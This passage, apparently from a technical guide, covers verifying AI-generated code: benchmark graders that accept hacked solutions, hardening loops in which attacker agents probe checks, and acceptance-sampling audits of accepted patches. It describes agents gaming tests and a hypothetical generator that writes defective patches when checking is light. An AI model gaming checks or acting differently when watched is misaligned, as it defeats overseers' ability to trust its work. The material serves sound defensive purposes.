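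Even for human-written code, a high mutation score can mislead. Larger test suites catch more planted faults and more real ones, so the two counts are correlated partly because of suite size. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) cites work by Papadakis and colleagues in which the correlation was weak among suites of equal size.

A model that can see the existing tests can plant faults that those tests miss. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026), 87.7% of such faults on HumanEval and 79.1% on MBPP passed the original tests but failed a much larger suite. These percentages don't estimate the false-accept rate, because the model chose the faults to pass the tests. The faults are useful for deciding which tests to add, and SWE-ABS used planted faults in the same way.

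A team can also change a correct output instead of the program that produced it. Rajan took the reference results for 40 Terminal-Bench-Science tasks and damaged them in 780 ways, for example by scaling or shuffling values. Five graders accepted clearly wrong results. One of them checked only the number of rows and the lowest value in each table. The attacks described above had not hacked any of the five.

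### Adding a test that blocks a wrong solution

Once a team has found a wrong solution that passes, it can add a test that the wrong solution must fail and the reference solution must pass. Running the test on both solutions is an easy way to confirm this, and skipping that step is risky.

When Rajan had a model write tests to block the attacks on SWE-bench Verified, 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result (61.9%) failed on the reference solution, so adding them would have made the gate reject a correct solution. Typical causes were a wrong import path or an assertion that required the opposite of the documented behaviour.

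An LLM judge was a poor substitute for running the tests. Over four versions of the repair process, the judge gave 92 verdicts that a new test blocked the wrong solution it targeted. Execution could decide 61 of these verdicts, and 30 were wrong. In 14 cases the reference solution failed the test, and in 16 both the reference and the wrong solution passed, so the test blocked nothing. In the version that accepted tests without running them, the judge marked seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but execution confirmed only one.

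Rajan's own tools also hid errors. One script applied the parts of a patch that fitted, dropped the rest without warning and ran the tests. A repaired check can then appear to reject a wrong solution that was never fully applied. The script should stop with an error whenever a patch doesn't apply in full, and a skipped test should count as a failure.

Repair worked much better with these checks in place. Every attack confirmed on the four newer benchmarks now has a new test or a corrected grader that accepts the reference and rejects the attack.

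A test that accepts the reference solution may still reject other correct solutions, so Yao and colleagues had a second agent check each new test against the instructions. For SWE-bench Pro V2, when an engineer rewrote a task's instructions to match its tests, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution wrote a solution from the new instructions. The change went ahead only if that solution passed the tests.

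### Hardening loops and their cost

A repair that blocks one attack often leaves others open. Luo and colleagues describe repairs that stopped the recorded attack but still let agents reach the same protected information by another route. They therefore replay the old attack, let agents make new attempts at the repaired task, and audit any new passes against the original standard.

Zeng and colleagues automate this process in a loop. They first move the check into a separate environment that the agent can't change, and copy in only the files that need grading. One agent with access to the check's code then attacks the check, and another repairs it. Each repair must pass three tests before the next round.

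- A reviewer confirms that the repair hasn't removed a real requirement.
- Known correct solutions still pass.
- A fresh agent can still solve the task from the instructions alone.

The agents in the loop used weaker models than those used to test the result. The table shows Claude Opus 5's results before and after hardening, as shares of individual attempts. SETA is a large set of automatically generated command-line tasks, and KernelBench tasks involve writing fast code for graphics processors.

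| Benchmark | Attacks that passed, before | After | After, if the attacker can read the check | Honest attempts that passed, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 69.9% | 12.1% | 63.1% | 93.1% | 91.2% |
| SETA | 90.1% | 35.1% | 74.2% | 95.3% | 90.3% |
| KernelBench | 93.1% | 0% | 81.1% | 98.7% | 98.1% |

On Terminal-Bench, separating the check from the agent cut the attack success rate from 69.9% to 30.1% before any repairs. Two rounds of repairs lowered the rate to 18.3%, but the next 13 lowered it only to 12.1%. Repairing each check just once, after collecting up to 15 attacks, left the rate at 24.5%. Even after all 15 rounds, at least one of three attack attempts succeeded on 17.6% of tasks.

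Checks do much worse against an attacker that can read them, and a team that plans to train against a check should take those results seriously. A generator in training may never see the code, but it can learn a lot about the check from the verdicts on thousands of attempts. As with the hardened judges in the previous section, a low success rate for one attacker doesn't mean the gaps are closed.

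On Terminal-Bench, the pass rate for honest attempts fell by 1.9 percentage points, so the hardened checks may reject about 2% of the solutions that they used to accept. Some of those solutions may have been defective, because the researchers did not review the honest attempts that passed. The three tests on each repair limited this drop. Without them, attack success fell further, to 7.5%, but only 71.2% of honest attempts passed.

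The earlier loop by Zhong and colleagues tested its KernelBench repairs only against the reference solution, which didn't use the standard method shown in the task's instructions. The final check rejected every attack but also every honest attempt. Relaxing two of the defences restored the honest pass rate to 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the attacks still failed. On Terminal-Bench, where a fresh agent tested each repair, attack success fell from 39% to 17%, but the honest pass rate also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%.

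Changing a check can't always stop it from accepting wrong outputs. One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. In the test environment, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion, so Zhong and colleagues conclude that such tasks need a different environment.

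## Auditing accepted outputs with sampling plans

A team that has measured and repaired its gate still needs to check whether the gate gets worse in use, usually by having reviewers examine a random sample of the outputs it has accepted. In the factory version, which the standards organisation ASTM calls "checking inspection", a supplier samples items that its staff have already inspected one by one, to see how well the staff did. In an AI system, the gate takes the place of the staff. The defective share of the sample estimates the gate's outgoing defect rate, not its false-accept rate.

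Engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories worked out the theory of sampling audits in the 1920s. *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (Dodge and Romig, 1929) describes how to decide from a sample whether to accept a batch of parts while inspecting as few parts as possible.

### The operating characteristic curve

A sampling plan (n, c) tells the inspector to check n items chosen at random from a batch and to accept the batch if at most c of them are defective. Suppose a share p of the batch is defective and the batch is much larger than the sample. The number of defects in the sample then follows a binomial distribution, so

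P(accept) = sum over k = 0, 1, …, c of [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* analyzes the plan (52, 3), which accepts a batch if a sample of 52 items contains at most three defects. If 3% of the batch is defective, the probabilities of finding zero, one, two and three defects are 0.2052, 0.3300, 0.2602 and 0.1341. These sum to 0.9295, so the plan accepts about 93% of such batches. Repeating the calculation for other defect rates gives the operating characteristic (OC) curve. The acceptance probability falls from 99.8% when 1% of the batch is defective to 50% at 7% and 11.5% at 12%.

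Designers usually choose a plan by fixing two points on the curve. The acceptable quality level is a defect rate the team is content with, and the producer's risk is the probability of rejecting a batch at that level. The rejectable quality level is a defect rate the team wants to reject, and the consumer's risk is the probability of accepting a batch at that level. According to *Attribute Sampling Plans*, the usual risks are 5% for the producer and 10% for the consumer. With an acceptable level of 2% and a rejectable level of 12%, NIST's plan has a producer's risk of 2% and a consumer's risk of 11.5%.

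The consumer's risk is a false-accept rate for batches. Like the false-accept rate for single outputs, it doesn't measure how many of the accepted items are bad. If nine in ten batches are 12% defective and the rest are 2% defective, about half of the batches that NIST's plan accepts are 12% defective.

Fixing both points gives two equations for n and c, which a computer can solve by search. European rules for measuring instruments set the two levels at 1% and 7%. Klauenberg, Müller and Elster (2021) show in *Hypothesis-based acceptance sampling for modules F and F1* that for these levels and a very large batch, the smallest plan with both risks at or below 5% is n = 109 and c = 3. Moving the two levels closer together requires a much larger sample. In an example from *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a batch of 500 needs a sample of 51 to separate 5% from 15% defective, and 226 to separate 5%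 from 8%.

### Plans that allow no defects

The simplest plan accepts a batch only if a sample of n outputs contains no defects, which happens with probability (1 − p)^n when the defect rate is p. Keeping the consumer's risk (the chance of accepting a bad batch) at 5% uses the same calculation as the rule of three. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of outputs are defective, the team needs a sample of 299 outputs with no defects. For 0.01%, it needs about 30,000.

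Batch size has little effect on how many outputs the team needs to check. In a batch of 1,000, the team would still need to check 258 to show that fewer than 1% are defective. Splitting a large batch into ten small ones therefore multiplies the work almost tenfold if the team needs a separate guarantee for each.

Zero-defect plans use small samples for a given consumer's risk, but they reject many good batches. The plan (299, 0), which samples 299 outputs and allows no defects, rejects 26% of batches with one defective output per 1,000 and 45% of batches with two. Müller (2019), in *Optimal acceptance sampling for modules F and F1*, found the same problem with the European rules. A sample of 42 with no defects allowed protects the consumer adequately, but it rejects 34% of batches with 1% defective, the acceptable level.

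These rejections can add more inspection than the smaller sample saves. In *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, Dodge and Romig (1941) compare plans for batches of 1,000 items that are typically 0.45% defective. Each plan has a 10% chance of accepting a batch that is 3% defective, and inspectors check every item in a rejected batch.

| Plan | Typical batches rejected | Average number of items checked |
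|---|---|---|
| (75, 0) | 29% | 340 |
| (125, 1) | 11% | 220 |
| (170, 2) | 4% | 205 |
| (325, 6) | Under 0.1% | 325 |

The plan with the smallest sample requires the most work, and (170, 2) requires the least.

If a team draws a second sample of 299 outputs whenever the first contains any defects, and accepts the batch if the second is clean, the chance of accepting a batch that is 1% defective rises from 5% to 9.7%. A second sample is legitimate only if the team has planned for it and included it in the calculation.

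### Rare and severe defects

Suppose one accepted patch in 10,000 deletes customer data. If the gate accepts a million patches a year, about 100 of them do this. A sample of 299 has only a 3% chance of including even one, so a clean audit provides almost no evidence about this kind of defect.

At a defect rate of 1 in 10,000, a batch of 10,000 patches contains one bad patch. Reviewers would have to read 9,500 patches to have a 95% chance of finding it. Dodge and Romig warn that sampling may not be appropriate when a fault would critically affect how a product works and inspecting every item is feasible.

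Most teams can't have people read every patch, but they can often identify where severe defects could occur. Suppose 2% of patches touch code that can delete data, and every data-deleting defect is among them. A defect rate of 0.01% across all patches is then 0.5% within this group, and 598 clean patches from the group are enough to rule out that rate with 95% confidence, compared with 30,000 from the whole batch. This works only if the group contains every dangerous patch, so the team should define the group broadly. If the group is small enough, the team can instead require human review of every patch in it, as Vercel does for protected parts of its code.

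### Sampling in stages

When a batch is very good or very bad, the first part of a sample is often enough to decide whether to accept the batch. Double sampling takes advantage of this. *Attribute Sampling Plans* compares the single plan (134, 3) for a batch of 1,000 with the following double plan.

1. Check 88 items. Accept the batch if at most one is defective, and reject it if four or more are.
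2. If two or three are defective, check another 88. Accept the batch if the two samples contain at most four defects in total.

Both plans accept about 8% of batches that are 5% defective. For batches that are 1% defective, the double plan accepts 98% instead of 97% and needs about 106 checks on average instead of 134.

Wald's sequential test (*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, 1945) allows a decision after every item. Suppose a team wants to accept batches that are 0.2% defective and reject those that are 1% defective, with a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting the former and a 5% risk of wrongly accepting the latter. It tracks the probability of the results so far at a 1% defect rate divided by their probability at 0.2%. This ratio starts at 1. Each defect multiplies it by 5, because a defect is five times as likely at 1% as at 0.2%. Each correct output multiplies it by 0.99 / 0.998,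 or about 0.992. The team rejects the batch when the ratio reaches 0.95 / 0.05, which is 19, and accepts it when the ratio falls to 1/19.

Taking logarithms turns these limits into two parallel lines on a chart of defects found against outputs checked:

reject if defects ≥ 0.00498 × checked + 1.82

accept if defects ≤ 0.00498 × checked − 1.82

The team accepts the batch after checking 366 outputs without finding a defect, and each defect it finds adds 201 to that number. It rejects the batch if it finds two defects in the first 36 outputs, three in the first 237 or four in the first 438.

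The smallest single plan with the same limits on risk is (913, 4), which checks 913 outputs and accepts the batch if at most 4 are defective. By Wald's approximations, the sequential test averages about 550 checks when the batch is 0.2% defective and about 330 when it is 1% defective. The true averages are somewhat higher because a single defect can carry the count well past the upper line. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with the same two risks needs fewer checks on average at either of the two defect rates.

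The sequential test suits reviews that finish quickly, because each result determines whether another review is necessary. If several people review patches in parallel and each review takes a day, a double plan is easier to run. BSI's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* assumes that defects occur randomly and independently. Patches written on the same afternoon may share a fault, so reviewers should work through the sample in random order rather than the order the agent wrote them.

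### What reaches users after an audit

An accepted batch keeps nearly all of its defects. Whether the audit makes the outputs better overall therefore depends on what the team does with rejected batches. In Dodge and Romig's scheme, inspectors check every item in a rejected batch and replace the defective ones. If the batch contains N items, the average share of defects left across all batches, known as the average outgoing quality, is

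P(accept) × p × (N − n) / N

For NIST's plan and batches of 10,000, the formulas give these results.

| Defective before the audit | Batches accepted | Defective after the audit | Average number checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.8% | 1.0% | 70 |
| 3% | 93.0% | 2.8% | 753 |
| 6% | 62.0% | 3.7% | 3,836 |
| 8% | 39.4% | 3.1% | 6,083 |
| 12% | 11.5% | 1.4% | 8,854 |

Good batches have few defects to begin with, and inspectors clean up most of the very bad ones. The average outgoing defect rate is highest for batches in between, at about 3.7%. This maximum is called the average outgoing quality limit (AOQL). It holds for any incoming defect rate, but only as an average, so a batch that is 12% defective and gets accepted still goes out with nearly 12% defects.

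The limit also depends on having people to do the full inspections. At an incoming rate of 6%, they would check more than a third of all outputs, which may be too many for a team that introduced a gate because nobody could read everything.

Resubmitting a rejected batch without repairing it provides no such protection. A batch that is 10% defective has a 22% chance of passing each audit, so it would pass after four or five audits on average. The generator has to rewrite the outputs, or the team has to strengthen the gate, before a new audit.

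### Auditing a continuous stream

Many AI systems produce outputs that don't come in natural batches. A coding agent's patches, for example, may merge one at a time all day. In 1943, Dodge proposed a plan, now called CSP-1, for factory lines that run this way. *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes* (Hryniewicz, 2011) describes the plan in two steps.

1. Check every item until i in a row are free of defects.
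2. Then check a random fraction f of the items. On finding a defect, return to step 1.

If the defect rate p is constant, the average share of items that inspectors check is

F = f / [f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i]

and, if they replace every defect they find, the share of defective items that remain is p(1 − F). A team that checks one patch in 20 after 100 clean ones in a row would get these results.

| Defective before the audit | Share checked | Defective after the audit |
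|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 6% | 0.19% |
| 1% | 13% | 0.87% |
| 2.5% | 40% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 90% | 0.5% |

The average outgoing quality limit (AOQL) is about 1.5%. The share of patches checked adjusts automatically, from little more than one in 20 when the generator produces few bad patches to nearly all of them when it produces many.

The formula assumes that the process is in "statistical control". Derman, Johns and Lieberman (1959), in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, define this to mean that each item has the same probability of being defective, independent of the other items. A stream of AI outputs stops meeting this condition when someone changes the model or the prompt.

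Without that assumption, the defect rate can be more than ten times the AOQL. Suppose the generator writes only correct patches when reviewers check every patch and only defective ones when they check one in 20. After 100 correct patches, an average of 19 defective ones get through before reviewers catch one, so 19 of every 120 patches, or 15.8%, are accepted with defects. Hryniewicz notes that White compared this case to an "evil demon" trying to outsmart the inspector, and that critics consider it unrealistic. An agent that could detect the level of checking might come closer to it than a factory machine would, so the team should keep that information out of the agent's environment.

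A sudden rise in the defect rate is a more ordinary risk. While reviewers check one patch in 20, an average of 19 defective patches get through before they catch the first one, whatever the new defect rate is. Catching one takes about 200 patches if 10% are defective, and about 2,000 if 1% are.

Under CSP-1, inspectors return to full checking after a single defect, which can make the workload hard to plan. Under CSP-2, a variant, they continue sampling and return to full checking only if they find a second defect within a set number of sampled items. Under CSP-3, they also check the next four items after the first defect, in case the process has suddenly become much worse. For a coding agent, CSP-3 is a sensible compromise because reading four extra patches takes little time.

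Wald and Wolfowitz devised plans whose long-run limit holds even if the defect rate changes. Girshick (1954), in *A Sequential Inspection Plan for Quality Control*, describes a similar plan for punched cards at the US Census Bureau. In its stricter form, inspectors divided the cards into groups of 20 and checked one random card from each. They stopped at the 16th error. If they had checked 400 or more cards by then, they started again. If they had checked fewer, say 250, they made up the difference by checking every card in the next 150 groups.

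The proof is short. In a group of k items, inspectors check one at random and leave k − 1 unchecked, so for each defect they find, they miss k − 1 on average. One round ends after m defects, so they miss about (k − 1)m. The round covers at least N groups, or kN items, so the average share of defects left is at most

[(k − 1) / k] × (m / N)

The limit is 3.8% when k = 20, m = 16 and N = 400. The inspectors checked one card in 50 after a good round and went back to one in 20 after a bad one.

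This limit is also an average, so defects may be concentrated in certain periods. Girshick (1948) warns in *Sampling Inspection Plans for Continuous Production* that output can be so "spotty" that the long-run guarantee loses much of its value. A team could meet a yearly limit of 3.8% and still merge many defective changes in the week after a model update.

### Tightening the audit after a rejection

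A team auditing a series of batches can switch between two sampling plans. *Attribute Sampling Plans* describes a simple version by Romboski. The inspector checks 20 items from each batch and normally allows one defect. After rejecting a batch, the inspector allows none until a batch passes.

| Plan | Accepts batches 2% defective | Accepts batches 8% defective |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, (20, 1) | 94% | 52% |
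| Tightened, (20, 0) | 67% | 19% |
| Switching between them | 92% | 28% |

Switching lowers the acceptance rate only slightly for good batches and nearly halves it for bad ones, without extra checks. These figures assume that the defect rate stays the same from batch to batch, so switching does little to stop a single bad batch in a good series from being accepted.

The choice of plan depends mainly on whether outputs can wait for an audit. A batch plan suits a set of generated training examples or a weekly release, because the team can hold everything until the audit ends. A continuous plan such as CSP-3 is better for patches that merge immediately, with the team returning to full checking whenever the generator changes. If the team waits for sampling to reveal the change, 19 defects could get through.

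### What counts as a batch

Dodge and Romig advise forming a batch only from items made under "the same essential conditions" and keeping items apart if their materials or methods differed. For AI outputs, these conditions include the model version, the prompt, the agent's tools, the kind of task, the number of retries, and the gate's version and threshold. A change in any of them should start a new batch.

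Combining outputs from different models in one batch can hide a high defect rate in one of them. Suppose 9,500 patches from an old model are 0.2% defective and 500 from its replacement are 8% defective. Only 0.59% of the combined batch is defective, so a claim that the rate is below 1% would be true. A random sample of 299 would include about 15 patches from the new model. Even if all 15 were correct, an auditor could conclude only that the new model's defect rate was below 18%.

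Starting a new batch for every small prompt edit would require too much reviewing, since each batch needs almost as large a sample as before. A reasonable compromise is to start a new batch for any new model or gate and for prompt changes that noticeably alter the outputs, and to record the other conditions with each patch so that reviewers can compare groups within the sample. As when measuring the gate, the team should sample at most one patch per task.

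### Reviewers who make mistakes

Dodge and Romig assumed that an inspector never overlooks a defect. Collins, Case and Bennett dropped that assumption in 1973, and Khan and Duffuaa (2002), in *Effect of Inspection Errors on the Performance of Inspection Plans*, set out the consequences. Let e₂ be the share of defective items that the inspector misses and e₁ the share of good items that the inspector wrongly flags. The share of items that appear defective is then

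apparent defect rate = p(1 − e₂) + (1 − p)e₁

The OC curve depends on the apparent defect rate. If reviewers miss 30% of defects and never flag a good item, a batch that is 10% defective appears to be 7% defective, and its chance of passing NIST's plan rises from 22% to 50%. In a zero-defect audit, a true defect rate of 1% appears as 0.7%, which raises the required sample from 299 to 427.

False flags affect zero-defect plans even more. If reviewers wrongly flag 1% of good outputs, the plan (299, 0) rejects 95% of batches that contain no defects. Allowing more flags would solve this but requires a much larger sample. With both kinds of error, a perfect batch appears to be 1% defective and one that is really 1% defective appears to be 1.69% defective, so separating the two with 5% risks takes about 3,000 checks. Having a second, more careful reviewer look at every flagged output takes much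 less work. In a good batch, this adds about three second reviews per 299 outputs.

In Khan and Duffuaa's example, missed defects raise the average outgoing quality, which is the average share of items still defective after inspection, at every incoming defect rate. False flags lower it by causing more full inspections. Because inspectors also miss defects during full inspections, the average can exceed the plan's supposed upper limit, the AOQL. If reviewers miss 30% of defects and 20% of outputs are defective to begin with, NIST's plan would leave about 6.8% defective, well above its AOQL of 3.7%.

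Reviewers' error rates can also change with fatigue and the time allowed (Duffuaa and Khan, 2005, *Impact of inspection errors on the performance measures*). Girshick observed that inspecting everything often leads to careless work. A team can monitor its reviewers by mixing patches with known defects into their queue and counting how many they catch. The best patches for this are real false accepts from earlier audits rather than planted bugs.

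### Why the gate can't audit itself

Suppose a team saves money by auditing accepted patches with the same test suite that the gate uses. Every patch in the batch has already passed those tests, so if the tests are deterministic, every patch passes again, including the defective ones. For these patches, e₂ is 1 and e₁ is 0, so the apparent defect rate is zero whatever the true rate is, and the audit would accept even a batch in which every patch was defective.

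A different automated check is better, but it will miss more of the defects that passed the gate than its ordinary false-accept rate suggests. Suppose an LLM judge and the gate each accept 10% of defective patches, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. By the formula for combined checks, the judge misses 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 55%, of the defects that passed the gate. A zero-defect audit would then need 665 patches, rather than the 332 needed at a 10% miss rate. The judge may also flag many good patches. The judges in Jin and Chen's study rejected at least 22.5% of correct functions, which would mean at least 67 false flags in a clean sample of 299.

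A judge can still help by choosing patches for people to read, as long as people also review a random sample of the patches it doesn't choose. Otherwise, nobody will find the defects that both the judge and the gate miss.

### An audit of 10,000 accepted patches

Suppose a coding agent submitted 14,000 patches in a month and the gate accepted 10,000 of them. The model, prompt and gate did not change, and each patch is for a different task, so the 10,000 accepted patches can form one batch. The team wants at most a 5% risk of rejecting a batch with an acceptable defect rate of 0.2%, and at most a 5% risk of accepting a batch with an unacceptable rate of 1%.

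The team first measures its reviewers' error rates. They catch 70 of 100 known false accepts, so e₂ is about 30%. A second reviewer checks every flag, which brings e₁ close to zero. The defect rates of 0.2% and 1% therefore appear as 0.14% and 0.7%.

A zero-defect plan would need 427 patches, but it would reject 45% of batches at the acceptable level. The team chooses (1310, 4) instead, which would reject about 4% of such batches. The 70% catch rate has a 95% interval of about 60% to 78%. A more cautious team would assume 60% and review about 1,525 patches.

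The reviewers confirm three defects among the 1,310 patches, so the team accepts the batch and fixes those three. Three defects in 1,310 is 0.23%, and dividing by the 70% catch rate gives an estimated defect rate of 0.33%, or about 33 patches in the batch. If the catch rate is right, the 95% upper limit on the defect rate is about 0.85%.

The next month, the gate again accepts 10,000 patches, but the reviewers confirm nine defects, so the team rejects the batch. The estimated defect rate is 0.98%, or about 98 defective patches. Reviewers would need a long time to read the other 8,690 patches and would still miss about 30% of the defects, so the team looks for common causes first. Six of the nine defective patches crash on an empty file. The team adds a test for empty files, runs it on all 10,000 patches, and fixes or reverts those that fail. It then draws a new random sample from the repaired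 batch, because the old sample led to the repair and can't be used to measure how well it worked.

The team can't tell from the audit alone whether the gate or the generator has become worse. To find out, it also has to label a sample of rejected patches.

| | First month | Second month, weaker gate | Second month, weaker generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches accepted | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
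| Estimated defective among accepted | 33 | 98 | 98 |
| Patches rejected | 4,000 | 4,000 | 12,000 |
| Estimated defective among rejected | 3,000 | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| False-accept rate | 1.1% | 3.2% | 1.1% |

In the middle column, the share of defective patches that the gate passes has tripled, so the team needs to repair the gate. In the last column, the gate works as well as before, but the agent is submitting three times as many defective patches.

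A rejected batch is therefore one reason to measure the gate's error rates again. The team should also do so in these cases:

- Someone changes the model, the prompt, the agent's tools or the number of retries, or trains the agent on the gate's verdicts.
- Someone changes the tests, the judge, the threshold or the program that reads the results.
- Reviewers or users find a severe defect, even if the batch passed its audit.
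- The gate's acceptance rate shifts. With 14,000 independent submissions and a usual rate of 71%, chance alone rarely moves it by more than a percentage point.
- Several audits pass, but their combined count is too high.

The plan (1310, 4), which samples 1,310 patches and accepts the batch if the team finds four or fewer defects, accepts about half of all batches that are 0.5% defective. A gate's defect rate can therefore more than double from 0.2% while the gate still passes several audits. Suppose the team finds four, three and four defects in three monthly audits. Each batch passes, but 11 defects in 3,930 patches correspond to a defect rate of about 0.4% after correction for missed defects. If the true rate were still 0.2%, the team would find 11 or more defects only about 2.5% of the time.
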